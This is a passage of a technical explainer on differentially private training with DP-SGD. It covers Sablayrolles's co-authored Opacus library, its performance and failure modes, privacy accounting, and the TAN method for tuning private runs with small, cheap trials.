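# Alexandre Sablayrolles's work on differentially private training: the Opacus library and the cost of tuning DP-SGD

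## What private training does, and Sablayrolles's part in it

Differentially private training fits a machine-learning model with a mathematical guarantee that limits how much the finished model can reveal about any one example in its training data. Private models are usually less accurate than ordinary ones and take far more computing to train. Alexandre Sablayrolles, a machine-learning researcher who worked on the subject at Meta AI, co-authored two works that deal with these drawbacks in practice. *Opacus* (Yousefpour, Shilov and colleagues, 2021) presented a free library for private training in PyTorch, a widely used software framework for neural networks. *TAN Without a Burn* (Sander, Stock and Sablayrolles, 2023) showed how to choose the settings of a private run from small trials that use less than a hundredth of the full run's computing.

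Such methods are needed because neural networks can memorize their training data. A language model learns grammar from its training text, but it can also store strings from single documents word for word. Sander and colleagues give credit card numbers as an example. Someone with access to the model may be able to extract them. In *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016) cite an earlier attack that recovered images from a facial recognition system by querying it. They wanted protection against a stronger attacker, who knows the whole training procedure, has the model's parameters (as anyone with the model on a phone does), and may even control every training record except the one under attack. Blocking a known attack or deleting duplicates from the data can reduce leakage, but neither gives any assurance against new attacks.

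### The guarantee

Dwork and colleagues devised differential privacy in 2006, with queries to databases in mind. Their definition compares two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one contains a single record the other lacks. Let M be a randomised procedure, here the whole of training, and let R be any set of models that training might produce. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every R,

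$$P[M(D) \in R] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M(D') \in R] + \delta .$$

The two numbers ε and δ make up the privacy budget. With δ set aside, the presence or absence of one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. At ε = 0 this factor is 1, so the model could not depend on its data. The factor is about 2.7 at ε = 1 and about 2,981 at ε = 8, the budget for which Sander and colleagues report their main result.

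At ε = 8, including one person's record can make an outcome up to 2,981 times as likely, which is a large factor. Suppose a hospital trains a model on its letters and fears that the model will complete a certain patient's name with her diagnosis. If this would happen by chance once in a million training runs without her letter, it could happen in up to 2,981 runs in a million with it, or 0.3%. If it would happen once in a thousand runs without her letter, the bound allows any probability up to certainty. An attacker who starts at even odds on whether her letter was in the training set could reach odds of up to 2,981 to 1.

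Taken at face value, ε = 8 is a weak guarantee. Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023) write in *How to DP-fy ML*, a practical guide from Google, that ε is usually set below 1 for simple database statistics, but that deep learning usually relaxes it to anything up to 10. They still see advantages in a weak but finite guarantee, partly because private training can make models more robust to the attacks that researchers actually try. The bound covers the worst case over all datasets and outcomes, so a typical record may leak much less than the bound allows.

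The second number, δ, is a small allowance for failure. Abadi and colleagues read it as the probability that the plain ε guarantee breaks. They prefer it to be smaller than 1/N, where N is the number of training examples, because a procedure that published one record picked at random would expose any given person with a probability of only 1/N. Sander and colleagues set δ to exactly 1/N, or about 8 × 10⁻⁷ for the 1.2 million photographs of ImageNet, a standard image-recognition dataset. According to Ponomareva and colleagues, when the stated bound fails under the Gaussian noise that private training uses, a looser bound still holds, so a failure need not expose whole records.

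The privacy guarantee also depends on what counts as a record. In both of Sablayrolles's papers, a record is one training example. A person who appears in fifty photographs therefore gets a much weaker guarantee for the fifty together than for each one. When users contribute many examples each, it may be better to treat all of a user's data as one record.

### One step of DP-SGD

To get such a guarantee, Abadi and colleagues put the protection inside the training loop. They rejected the more obvious method, adding random noise to the final weights after ordinary training, because there is generally no tight bound on how far one example can move those weights, and enough noise to cover the worst case would ruin the model.

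Ordinary training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Each step takes a batch of examples, computes the gradient (the change to the weights that would most quickly reduce the model's error on the batch), and moves the weights slightly in that direction. DP-SGD, the private version, needs a separate gradient for each example.

1. Draw a batch by including every example in the dataset independently with probability q = B/N, where B is the batch size wanted on average.
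2. Compute the per-sample gradient g_i for each example i in the batch, that is, the change to the weights that this example alone calls for.
3. Clip it: divide g_i by the larger of 1 and ‖g_i‖/C, where ‖g_i‖ is its length and C, the clipping norm, is the greatest length allowed.
4. Sum the clipped gradients.
5. Add independent Gaussian noise to every coordinate of the sum, with standard deviation σC. The number σ is the noise multiplier.
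6. Divide by B to get a noisy average.
7. Update the weights with this average, scaled by the learning rate.

In one line, the noisy gradient is

$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_i \frac{g_i}{\max(1, \|g_i\|/C)} + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right).$$

In a batch of three examples whose gradients have lengths 0.5, 2 and 10, with C = 1, the divisors are 1, 2 and 10. Clipping therefore scales the gradients by 1, 0.5 and 0.1, which leaves their directions unchanged and gives them lengths of 0.5, 1 and 1. If all three pointed the same way, the longest would supply 80% of the sum before clipping and 40% after. More importantly, removing any one example now changes the sum by at most 1, whatever that example contains, so the largest change the noise must hide is known. Ordinary training sometimes clips gradients too, but clipping after averaging is usually enough there. Private training has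 to clip each example's gradient before averaging, because otherwise the gradient of length 10 would still largely determine the average's direction.

The noise is large for a batch this small. Sander and colleagues use σ = 2.5 on ImageNet. With C = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 2.5 in each of the model's millions of coordinates, while the sum of the three clipped gradients has a length of at most 2.5. The noise in the sum stays the same size however many examples are added, so dividing by their reference batch size, B = 16,384, reduces its standard deviation to about 0.00015 per coordinate.

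The first step in the list, known as Poisson sampling, also contributes to privacy. On ImageNet at that batch size, q is a little over 1%, so any given photograph is left out of nearly 99 steps in every 100 and cannot leak in those steps. An attacker does not know which steps those were, and accounting for this uncertainty gives a much stronger guarantee than if every example were used in every step. Poisson sampling also makes the batch size vary at random, here by a hundred or so either way. Abadi and colleagues assumed this kind of sampling in their analysis, but in practice they shuffled the data and cut it into equal groups for efficiency. Strictly, the ε they computed applies to a slightly different procedure from the one they ran.

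### Adding up the cost

A photograph left out of nearly 99% of training steps is still used more than 900 times in a run of 72,000 steps, the length of one of the ImageNet set-ups that Sander and colleagues study. Each use leaks a little information about the photograph. A privacy accountant adds up these losses, calculating ε from the sampling rate q, the noise multiplier σ, the number of steps S and the chosen δ. It uses neither the data nor the gradients, so a practitioner can know the guarantee before training starts. The learning rate and the architecture do not affect the result, and neither does the clipping threshold C, because σ expresses the noise as a multiple of C.

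The privacy guarantee that can be proved depends heavily on the quality of the accounting. For a run of 10,000 steps with q = 0.01, σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, Abadi and colleagues found that the best general theorem then available gave ε ≈ 9.34, while their own method, the moments accountant, gave 1.26. This reduced the factor e^ε from more than 11,000 to about 3.5 for the same model with the same noise.

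Opacus and the TAN paper both rely on a later form of this accounting, based on Rényi differential privacy. Ilya Mironov, who introduced it in 2017, is also an author of both the DP-SGD paper and the Opacus paper. It measures the distance between the distribution of outcomes with a record, P, and the distribution without it, Q, by the Rényi divergence

$$D_\alpha(P \,\|\, Q) = \frac{\log \int P(x)^{\alpha}\, Q(x)^{1-\alpha}\, dx}{\alpha-1}.$$

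The integral runs over all possible outcomes x. The order α is any number above 1, and a larger α gives more weight to the rare outcomes that would be most revealing. What makes this measure convenient is that, at a fixed α, the costs of successive steps simply add. If one step costs g_α(σ, q), then S steps cost S times as much, and a conversion at the end gives the familiar budget:

$$\varepsilon = \min_{\alpha}\left[\, S\, g_\alpha(\sigma, q) + \frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\alpha-1} \right].$$

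A large α makes the second term small and the first one large, so the calculation covers many values of α and keeps the lowest total. If δ = 10⁻⁵ and the best α is 11, the second term is about 1.15. If the steps contribute 2 in all, ε is 3.15. A run twice as long would add 4 instead of 2, giving an ε of 5.15 or a little less, well below double the original. The result is still an upper bound. Sander and colleagues mention newer accountants that give tighter bounds, which can lower the ε of a finished run without changing the model.

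### Two obstacles in practice

The first difficulty in running DP-SGD is that the usual software does not supply the per-sample gradients that clipping needs. PyTorch and TensorFlow, mainly for speed, give the user only the gradient averaged over the batch, and nobody can recover the three lengths in the example above from their average. Processing the examples one at a time gives the right gradients but wastes graphics processors, which are built to handle many examples in parallel. Yousefpour and colleagues wrote Opacus to compute the separate gradients for a whole batch at once.

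The other difficulty is that good accuracy requires very large batches. A larger B also raises q, so each step loses more privacy and σ has to rise to hold ε fixed. But σ rises more slowly than B, so the noise in the averaged gradient shrinks. Sander and colleagues cite a private training run of the language model BERT with batches of two million examples. In image recognition, De and colleagues added more computation in 2022 by averaging the gradients of several altered copies of each picture before clipping. Reproducing their ImageNet result at ε = 8 takes four days on 32 A100 graphics processors, whereas a leading non-private result takes a few hours on the same hardware.

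A single run that takes four days on 32 A100s uses 128 processor-days. Nobody gets the learning rate, the architecture and the data augmentation right at the first attempt, and trying twenty combinations would take seven years on one A100. The TAN paper starts from this problem.

### Sablayrolles's work on privacy

Sablayrolles studied what can be learned about training data from a trained model before he worked on preventing such leaks. His dblp publication list begins in 2016 with work on similarity search, which means finding near matches in large collections. It then lists a study of memorisation in image-recognition networks in 2018 and one of membership inference, which means telling from a trained model whether a given example was in its training set, in 2019. A 2020 paper, *Radioactive data*, dealt with tracing data through a model's training.

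Opacus followed in 2021. Sablayrolles is third of the paper's twelve authors, and a footnote marks him as one of the equal contributors. The only individual task the footnote mentions is Jessica Zhao's work on the benchmarks, so it doesn't show which parts of the library are his. His page in ML Anthology, an index of conference papers, lists the Opacus paper as a NeurIPS 2021 workshop paper and *TAN Without a Burn* as a main conference paper at ICML 2023. He is the last of three authors on the TAN paper. The first, Tom Sander, was a doctoral student at Meta and the École polytechnique, and names Sablayrolles and the second author, Pierre Stock, as earlier advisers of his thesis.

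Alongside these two works, Sablayrolles co-wrote other privacy papers in 2022 and 2023, on membership inference and its theoretical limits, defending against the reconstruction of training data, measuring leakage in federated learning (where the data stay on users' devices), and generating tabular data privately with language models. The tabular-data paper, from June 2023, is his last on private training in dblp's list, which runs to October 2025. *Mistral 7B*, an October 2023 paper on a language model from the French company Mistral AI, lists both him and Stock as authors, and his later papers in the list are also from Mistral. Petralia, Gavaudan, Joosen and colleagues (2026) still name him among hundreds of contributors in *Timestral*, a report on Mistral's forecasting models, but don't give anyone's employer. His public record on private training consists of papers, each with at least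 two co-authors.

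## Making a PyTorch training run private with Opacus

An ordinary PyTorch script builds a model, an optimizer (the object that updates the weights) and a data loader (the object that serves the batches), and then loops over the batches. Opacus takes these three objects and returns private versions of them, after which the loop runs as before. By Yousefpour and colleagues' count, the change can take as few as two lines of code. For a run that aims at ε = 8, they could look like this:

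```python
engine = PrivacyEngine()
model, opt, loader = engine.make_private_with_epsilon(
    module=model, optimizer=opt, data_loader=loader,
    target_epsilon=8.0, target_delta=8e-7,
    epochs=20, max_grad_norm=1.0)
```

The private model records a separate gradient for each example. The private optimizer clips each of these gradients to a maximum norm C, set by `max_grad_norm`, and adds the noise. The private loader draws batches by Poisson sampling. The user sets the learning rate and batch size in the original optimizer and loader, as usual.

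Users can set the noise in two ways. The basic method, `make_private`, takes the noise multiplier σ directly, and the user can query the engine at any point for the ε used so far. The variant above takes a target ε and δ with a number of epochs (passes over the data), and searches for a σ that meets the target. That σ is chosen for the given number of epochs, so a user who trains for 30 epochs with noise meant for 20 will exceed the target ε.

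The paper describes a default privacy accountant based on Rényi differential privacy. According to the documentation page Opacus' *Privacy Engine*, the default is now PRV, a numerical method that usually gives tighter bounds. For a run of 10,000 steps with σ = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) reports an upper bound on ε of 3.43 from Rényi accounting and 1.96 from a numerical accountant of the same general kind as PRV. A user who asks for a given ε can therefore train with less noise under the newer accountant for the same guarantee.

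### One gradient per example

Ordinary training already computes everything that a per-sample gradient needs. Take a linear layer, which multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W. For example i, let x_i be the layer's input and h_i the gradient of the error with respect to the layer's output. Backpropagation, the pass that works backwards from the error through the network, produces h_i on its way. The gradient for the weights is then

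$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = \sum_i h_i x_i^{\top}.$$

Each term in this sum is the gradient that example i contributes. It is an outer product, a table containing the product of every entry of h_i with every entry of x_i. PyTorch does the multiplication and the sum in a single operation, so it never stores the separate terms in memory.

Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, and the batch holds two examples, with x₁ = (1, 2), h₁ = (3, 0), x₂ = (2, 1) and h₂ = (1, −1). Their gradients are

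$$G_1=\begin{pmatrix}3&6\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad G_2=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\-2&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

DP-SGD has to clip the first table, of length 6.7, more than the second, of length 3.2, so it needs each table separately, not just their sum.

Opacus gets per-example gradients with hooks, small functions that PyTorch runs whenever data pass through a layer. One hook stores the layer's input x_i on the forward pass, and another stores the gradient at its output, h_i, on the backward pass. A batched outer product then computes the gradients for all examples at once, without summing them over the batch. The developers wrote a formula of this kind by hand for each common type of layer. For other layers, version 1.2 added a generic method that is up to 50% slower, according to the release notes (Opacus' *Releases*).

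PyVacy, another PyTorch library, processes examples one at a time. Yousefpour and colleagues trained a small network on the MNIST handwritten digits with both libraries. When they raised the batch size from 16 to 2,048, the time per epoch fell from 16 seconds to 0.21 with Opacus, but went from 109 seconds to 112 with PyVacy.

### Fitting the gradients into memory

Storing these gradients takes a lot of memory. One gradient for a network the size of ResNet-50, a common image model with 25.6 million weights, takes about 102 MB at 4 bytes per weight. Ordinary training stores one gradient for the whole batch, while Opacus stores one per example, which comes to 6.6 GB for 64 examples and 1.7 TB for the 16,384 in the reference ImageNet batch. The A100 graphics processors in the Opacus benchmarks have 40 GB of memory each.

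More generally, let L be the memory that the weights take and A the memory for one example's data and outputs. Ignoring intermediate results, a batch of b examples needs

$$bA + 2L \ \text{ in ordinary training}, \qquad bA + (1+b)L \ \text{ in private training}.$$

Layers with few weights need little extra memory. In Yousefpour and colleagues' measurements, normalisation layers needed at most about a third more. A linear layer at a batch size of 512 needed 129 times as much, rising from 8.4 MB to 1,083 MB, and an embedding layer, which holds a table of word vectors, needed 334 times as much. The stored gradients account for only about half of the linear layer's 1,083 MB, so 6.6 GB for 64 examples is a minimum.

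When a batch is too large for memory, Opacus can process it in smaller pieces. For example, it can split a logical batch of 16,384 examples into 256 physical batches of 64. After each physical batch, it clips the 64 gradients, adds them to a running total and discards them. It adds the noise and updates the weights only after the last physical batch. The update and its privacy loss are the same as if all the examples had fitted at once, but the stored gradients never take more than 6.6 GB.

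This makes very large batches possible on modest hardware, though small physical batches use the processor less efficiently. In *Towards Efficient and Scalable Implementation of Differentially Private Deep Learning*, Rodriguez Beltran, Tobaben and colleagues (2024) found that an A100 could hold 268 examples at a time when training a vision transformer with 86.6 million weights in the ordinary way, but only 35 with Opacus. They also found that speed levels off as physical batches grow, so users don't need to fill the memory.

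Ghost clipping, which Opacus added in 2024, avoids storing each example's gradient. The amount by which a gradient is clipped depends only on its length, and for a linear layer with one input vector per example, that is the length of h_i times the length of x_i. In the example above, h₁ has length 3 and x₁ has length √5, so the gradient's length is about 6.7, computed without building G₁. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, Opacus can compute the length from 2,000 numbers per example instead of storing a gradient with a million entries.

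The method takes two backward passes. The first computes the length of each example's gradient over the whole network. Opacus then multiplies each example's loss by its clipping factor, the smaller of 1 and C divided by that length. The second pass, an ordinary one on the weighted losses, gives the sum of the clipped gradients directly.

PyTorch's *Enabling Fast Gradient Clipping and Ghost Clipping in Opacus* reports a test that trained 7.6 million of the more than 100 million weights in the language model BERT on a 16 GB P100 GPU. At a batch size of 128, ordinary training used 1.04 GB of memory, standard Opacus 4.55 GB and ghost clipping 1.32 GB. At a batch size of 1,024, standard Opacus ran out of memory, while ghost clipping used the same 12.7 GB as ordinary training and took 5 seconds per step, compared with 4.2 for ordinary training. The difference in time was small partly because most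 of the weights were frozen, so the forward pass took up most of each step.

Yousefpour and colleagues trace the idea to earlier work by Ian Goodfellow and others, and in the final version of their paper they planned to adopt improvements of this kind. Opacus added it after Sablayrolles had published his last listed paper on private training. The first version of the feature covered only linear layers. For other layers, Opacus computes the gradients one layer at a time and discards each layer's gradients after measuring their lengths.

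### How fast is it?

An earlier version of the Opacus paper called the library's performance ["best-in-class"]. In the final version, Yousefpour and colleagues wrote that it outperforms existing frameworks for private training and is competitive with custom compiled code. Their timings support the final wording better. They trained four small networks on one A100, using December 2021 software versions. The table gives the median time per epoch in seconds at their smallest and largest batch sizes. The JAX and TensorFlow columns are for custom compiled programs that earlier researchers had written for the task.

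| Task and number of weights | Batch size | PyTorch, not private | Opacus | JAX | TensorFlow | PyVacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, convolutional, 26,010 | 16 | 5.82 | 15.81 | 3.72 | 13.55 | 109.08 |
| | 2,048 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 7.44 | 112.28 |
| CIFAR-10 images, convolutional, 605,226 | 16 | 11.07 | 32.02 | 10.20 | 41.51 | 198.35 |
| | 2,048 | 0.79 | 1.89 | 2.60 | 30.73 | 192.76 |
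| IMDb reviews, embedding, 160,098 | 16 | 1.54 | 3.49 | 0.74 | 1.93 | 18.73 |
| | 2,048 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 18.65 |
| IMDb reviews, LSTM, 1,081,002 | 16 | 14.08 | 358.80 | 25.61 | 21.99 | 201.27 |
| | 2,048 | 0.34 | 9.94 | 4.22 | 1.44 | 202.34 |

Across four tasks and eight batch sizes, Opacus was the fastest private option in 4 of 32 cases, all on CIFAR-10 with batches of 256 or more. JAX was fastest in most of the others. However, this ranking uses median epoch times, which understate the total time for compiled programs because they spend much of their first epoch compiling. In the worst case, JAX's first epoch took 101 times as long as a later one, so a 20-epoch run would take about six times as long as 20 median epochs. Among ready-made libraries, Opacus was faster than BackPACK wherever BackPACK could run, and faster than PyVacy everywhere except on the LSTM at a batch size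 of 16.

On the first three tasks, private training with Opacus took roughly two to three times as long as ordinary PyTorch. On the LSTM, a recurrent network that reads text word by word, it took 25 to 30 times as long. Most of this gap comes from Opacus replacing PyTorch's recurrent layers, which don't expose what the hooks need, with its own. These replacements are up to 11 times slower even before they collect any gradients. Collecting the gradients then roughly doubles the time.

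The largest of these networks has about a million weights, which is tiny by current standards. Rodriguez Beltran and colleagues fine-tuned every weight of larger networks on an A100. Opacus was 2.6 to 3.2 times slower than ordinary PyTorch on vision transformers of 6 million to 631 million weights, and 4 to 8 times slower on ResNets, where the wider networks slowed down the most. Most of the extra time went into the backward pass, which took 681 milliseconds instead of 164 in their profile. Ghost clipping from other libraries roughly halved the slowdown, and their own JAX program, which also used Poisson sampling, was only about 1.2 times slower than ordinary PyTorch.

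In *JAX-Privacy*, McKenna, Andrew and colleagues (2026) at Google compared their library of that name with Opacus on an RTX 3060, a consumer graphics card with 12 GB of memory. JAX-Privacy processed 1.7 to 6.2 times as many examples per second in the seven cases with an Opacus figure. Opacus was more than 10 times slower than ordinary PyTorch on a convolutional network of about 10 million weights, but only about 1.5 times slower on small and medium transformers. The researchers used default settings, which for Opacus means no ghost clipping, and they had an interest in the outcome. Still, their results agree with the 2021 table that speed is a reason to choose JAX over Opacus, whose advantage is that it works with existing PyTorch code.

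Opacus seems to be widely used. Rodriguez Beltran and colleagues call it the most used implementation of DP-SGD and the most mature of those they tested, though they give no user numbers. NVIDIA documents a private-training tool that uses the Opacus accountant if the one it tries first fails. Development has continued, and version 1.6.0, from May 2026, added support for splitting large models across several processors.

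### How private runs go wrong

A mistake in private training can make a model more accurate than it should be, because the privacy protection that would have lowered its accuracy is missing. This makes the mistake harder to notice than one in ordinary training, which usually produces a bad model. McKenna and colleagues regard such silent failures as perhaps the most dangerous problem in the field.

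Batch normalisation, for instance, is a common layer that rescales each example using the mean and spread of the whole batch, so every example affects the gradients of all the others. Removing one odd photograph from a batch of 64 can therefore change each of the other 63 clipped gradients by up to 2C, which happens when a gradient of length C reverses direction. Counting the photograph's own gradient, the sum could move by up to 127C, while the noise is only large enough to hide a change of C. Opacus does not train models with batch normalisation, but it can replace some unsuitable layers with close equivalents.

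The check covers a list of known problems, which Yousefpour and colleagues state is not exhaustive. They also state that Opacus cannot determine in general whether a model keeps its examples independent, so a user's own code that subtracts the batch average could pass. In the PyTorch forum thread *DPOptimizer*, a user asked about a graph network whose data don't follow the usual batch layout. Someone replied that Opacus might not detect the problem, and the privacy guarantee would still be broken.

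#### Shuffling instead of Poisson sampling

The user can also break the privacy guarantee by setting `poisson_sampling=False`. Opacus then keeps the original data loader, which usually shuffles the data into equal batches, but the accountant still calculates the privacy loss as if the batches came from Poisson sampling. Abadi and colleagues' own experiments had the same mismatch. The Opacus documentation acknowledges it but says the result may be a good approximation where Poisson sampling is unfeasible.

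Shuffling can give much weaker privacy than Poisson sampling. For the run of 10,000 steps described earlier, which makes one pass over the data at σ = 0.5, Chua and colleagues proved that ε is more than 10.99 with shuffling and less than 1.96 with Poisson sampling. The factor e^ε rises from about 7 to more than 59,000. At σ = 1.3 both values of ε are small, but shuffling still gives more than 0.26, compared with less than 0.031 for Poisson sampling.

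Shuffling data into fixed-size batches can leak more about an example than Poisson sampling does, because shuffling puts each example in exactly one batch per epoch. In the worst case, the attacker knows every example except the target and can recognise the noisy result of a batch that contains only known examples. Each batch recognised this way helps the attacker narrow down which batch contains the target. Poisson sampling draws each batch independently, so ruling out one batch doesn't help locate the target in another.

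Chua and colleagues describe Opacus as a rare exception because it offers Poisson sampling. A follow-up, *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), showed that the gap persists over several epochs. It also explained that people switch Poisson sampling off because the Opacus version works well only if the program can read any example quickly, for instance when the whole dataset is in memory. Models trained with and without Poisson sampling performed about equally well at the same σ, so accuracy is no reason to switch it off. NVIDIA's tool leaves Poisson sampling off by default, although its documentation describes the option as needed for proper accounting.

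A better solution is to prepare Poisson batches in advance on many machines and cap their size, as in the follow-up paper. Another, which Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2025) propose in *Bridging the Privacy Accounting Gap in DP-SGD*, is to assign each example to one batch at random, independently of the others. This is about as easy as shuffling. In the practical settings they tested, it gives privacy similar to or better than that of Poisson sampling, provided the user also switches to the accounting method designed for this kind of sampling.

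#### An accounting error in Opacus itself

Even a user who does everything right depends on the library's own code. Opacus offers adaptive clipping, which adjusts C during training according to how many gradients fall below it. That count also reveals something about the data, so it needs noise of its own, σ_u. To pay for it within the same budget, Opacus raises the noise on the gradients from σ to

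$$\sigma_{\text{eff}} = \left(\sigma^{-2} - (2\sigma_u)^{-2}\right)^{-1/2}.$$

The accountant should use σ, which covers both releases together. According to the developers' description of the change, reproduced by Coveralls (2026), it used σ_eff until a fix in March 2026. Since σ_eff is always larger than σ, the reported ε was too low. With σ = 1, the accountant assumed 15% more noise than it should have when σ_u = 1, but only about 0.1% more when σ_u = 10. The fix reached users in version 1.6.0, and ε needs to be recalculated for any run that used adaptive clipping in an affected version.

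#### A model that never trained

In 2026 a user reported the opposite failure, in which privacy held but the model did not train. The user was combining Opacus with LoRA, which freezes a language model and trains a small set of added weights. GPT-2 small has 125 million weights, and LoRA added about 600,000. Imran Ahamed, who helped investigate, describes the case in *The DP-LoRA silent corruption* (2026). The user trained two models at three privacy budgets, and the six runs took about 45 hours of processor time. The logs looked normal, but all six models were useless. They were also equally bad at every ε, which was suspicious because a looser budget should give a better model. The user then compared a LoRA weight with its starting value and found that it had not changed.

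The user first suspected a new version of PEFT, the library that supplies LoRA. Ahamed tested the suspected versions on a computer without a GPU, and all of them worked. Iden Kalemaj, who maintains Opacus, then suggested moving the model to the GPU before the rest of the set-up, and with that change the weights updated. Ahamed attributes the failure to Opacus attaching its hooks to weights that PyTorch later replaced when it moved the model. The successful test is stronger evidence for the fix than for this explanation. The safe order is to move the model to the GPU, add LoRA, switch the model to training mode and only then call Opacus.

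Ahamed's example code also sets `poisson_sampling=False`, because GPT-2 fails on the empty batches that Poisson sampling occasionally produces. He calls training without Poisson sampling a valid form of DP-SGD, but the accountant's ε does not apply to it. A larger batch is a better fix because it makes empty batches rarer. If the expected batch size is B, the chance of an empty batch is about e^(−B) per step, which is nearly 2% for B = 4, about one in nine million for B = 16, and negligible at the sizes that private training usually needs.

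To catch the LoRA failure early, Ahamed recommends copying a trainable weight, running one step and checking that the weight has changed. This takes about five lines of code and would have saved the 45 hours. The check would miss a related fault, in which the gradients are zero but noise still reaches the weights and changes them at random. A user can rule this out by also looking at the per-sample gradients before the optimizer adds noise. In standard mode, Opacus stores them under `grad_sample`.

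## Tuning a private run with cheap trial runs

Opacus makes a run private but leaves the learning rate, data augmentation and batch size to the user, and each full-size trial of these settings on ImageNet takes 128 days of A100 time. Sander and colleagues reduce this compute by running trials with a small batch and proportionally little noise. Privacy depends on σ, the noise relative to one clipped gradient, while learning depends on σ/B, the noise left after averaging over a batch of size B. Because the small trial keeps σ/B the same, it should learn much as the full run does, although it gives almost no privacy itself.

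### The total amount of noise

Take a model with a single weight, and suppose that clipping leaves every example's gradient at exactly C. An example moves the average gradient by C/B whenever it is in the batch, which happens with probability q = B/N. Over S steps its expected contribution is

$$S \cdot \frac{B}{N} \cdot \frac{C}{B} = \frac{SC}{N}.$$

The noise in each averaged gradient has a standard deviation of σC/B. Because the noise is independent from step to step, its variances add, giving Sσ²C²/B² for the whole run. Dividing the squared signal by twice this variance gives

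$$\eta^2 = \frac{(SC/N)^2}{2S\sigma^2C^2/B^2} = \frac{q^2 S}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The factor of 2 is a convention that simplifies later formulas. The number η is the signal-to-noise ratio of one example, and the clipping norm cancels out of it. The inverse of η is the total amount of noise, or TAN.

The best ImageNet run in the paper used B = 32,768, S = 18,000 and σ = 2.5, with N = 1.28 million. In the one-weight model with C = 1, each photograph contributes 0.0140 over the whole run, while the accumulated noise has a standard deviation of 0.0102. This gives η ≈ 0.97.

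To get from η to ε, Sander and colleagues looked at the Rényi cost of a single step, g_α(σ, q). They found numerically that it is close to αq²/(2σ²) when σ is above about 2. The cost of S steps is then αη², and the usual conversion puts ε at about

$$\min_\alpha\left[\alpha\eta^2 + \frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\alpha-1}\right].$$

The minimum lies where (α − 1)η² equals log(1/δ)/(α − 1), which leads to

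$$\varepsilon \approx \eta^2 + 2\eta\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)}.$$

For the ImageNet run, with δ = 8 × 10⁻⁷, the best α is about 4.9, and the formula gives ε ≈ 0.94 + 7.27 ≈ 8.2, compared with 8.00 from the full accountant. This error doesn't matter for planning, and the formula makes some trade-offs easy to see. For example, doubling the batch size and taking a quarter of the steps leaves ε almost unchanged.

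### Why σ should be between 2 and 4

At low σ, shrinking the batch and the noise in proportion greatly weakens privacy, even though the formula gives the same value because it depends only on q/σ for a fixed number of steps. One example can shift the sum of gradients by C, which is 0.4 standard deviations of the noise at σ = 2.5 but two standard deviations at σ = 0.5. An attacker who sees every update can then start to pick out the steps that used the example, so random sampling no longer hides it.

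A formula that Zhiqi Bu and others derived in 2020, which Sander and colleagues cite, gives an idea of how steep the rise is. It measures the privacy loss of a run as

$$q\sqrt{S\,(e^{1/\sigma^2}-1)}.$$

When σ is large, e^(1/σ²) − 1 is close to 1/σ², and the measure reduces to √2 η. If η stays fixed while σ falls, the measure exceeds this value by 2% at σ = 4, 7% at σ = 2 and 31% at σ = 1. It is 3.7 times this value at σ = 0.5 and about 745 times at σ = 0.25. Sander and colleagues call this rise a "privacy wall", and their plots show no meaningful guarantee below σ = 0.5.

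They think the rise reflects a real leak, at least to an attacker who sees every intermediate update, as standard accounting assumes. Someone who receives only the finished model may learn less, but when they wrote, this had been proved only for convex models, which excludes neural networks.

They recommend a σ between 2 and 4, which gives nearly all the available privacy without larger batches than necessary. When σ is below 2, doubling both B and σ can lower ε a great deal with little or no loss of accuracy. When σ is above 4, halving both hardly changes ε and halves the computing. Most of the leading private runs of the time already used values between 2 and 4, found by trial and error.

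### Why large batches help

In *Subsampling is not Magic*, Räisä, Jälkö and Honkela (2024) strengthen the case for large batches. They split the random variation in a private gradient into two parts. One comes from the choice of examples in the batch and always shrinks as the batch grows. The other comes from the added noise and is proportional to (σ/q)², where σ has to rise with q to keep ε fixed.

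Räisä and colleagues proved that in the limit of many steps, the σ needed for a given budget becomes proportional to q, so the effect of the added noise no longer depends on the batch size. A long run needs a large σ, and under heavy noise an example that enters a fraction q of the batches at full strength looks the same as one that enters every batch at strength q. This is also why ε can depend on q/σ alone in the TAN formula. The Rényi bounds behind that formula are not tight, so they were not enough to establish the result. Räisä and colleagues instead used the smallest ε that any accountant could prove.

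Their numerical results for a finite number of steps favour large batches even more, because σ/q keeps falling as q grows. They conclude that sampling reduces computation but doesn't improve accuracy for a given privacy budget.

If the number of passes over the data is fixed, S is proportional to 1/q, and a constant η makes σ proportional to √q. In *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners*, Li, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) had already found that this square-root rule underestimates the σ that privacy requires when the batch size, and therefore q, is small. A simple recipe for scaling the learning rate with the batch size relies on the rule, and the recipe failed below q = 1/256 on one of their text-generation tasks. The ImageNet run is well above that threshold, with q at about 1/39.

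### The procedure and what it saves

In practice the method has five steps.

1. Fix the private target run. Choose ε and δ, and solve the formula for η, which gives η = √(log(1/δ) + ε) − √log(1/δ). Then choose S and a σ between 2 and 4, which determines B. For ε = 8, S = 72,000 and σ = 2.5 on ImageNet, η is 0.95 and B comes to about 16,000. Sander and colleagues used 16,384, following earlier work.
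2. Divide B and σ by the same factor and keep S. A factor of 128 gives B = 128 and σ ≈ 0.02. The trial still clips each gradient to C, and the noise in the averaged gradient is the same as in the full run.
3. Search the ordinary hyperparameters with these small runs.
4. Search B and S at constant η, again with small runs. Keeping σ fixed, a quarter of the steps goes with twice the batch size and, in the paper, four times the learning rate.
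5. Train once at full size with the best settings, and report the ε from the accountant instead of the formula's estimate.

In the third step, Sander and colleagues tried six learning rates and three kinds of data augmentation, with up to 16 altered copies per picture. They also tried five values each for momentum, dampening (which weakens each new gradient's effect on the momentum) and the decay rate used to average the weights over time. Of the architectures they compared, NF-ResNet-50, a convolutional network without normalisation layers, did best and vision transformers did worst. DP-SGD without momentum beat Adam-type optimizers even on the transformers, which normally train better with Adam.

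For the fourth step, they simulated four combinations at σ = 2.5/64 without data augmentation:

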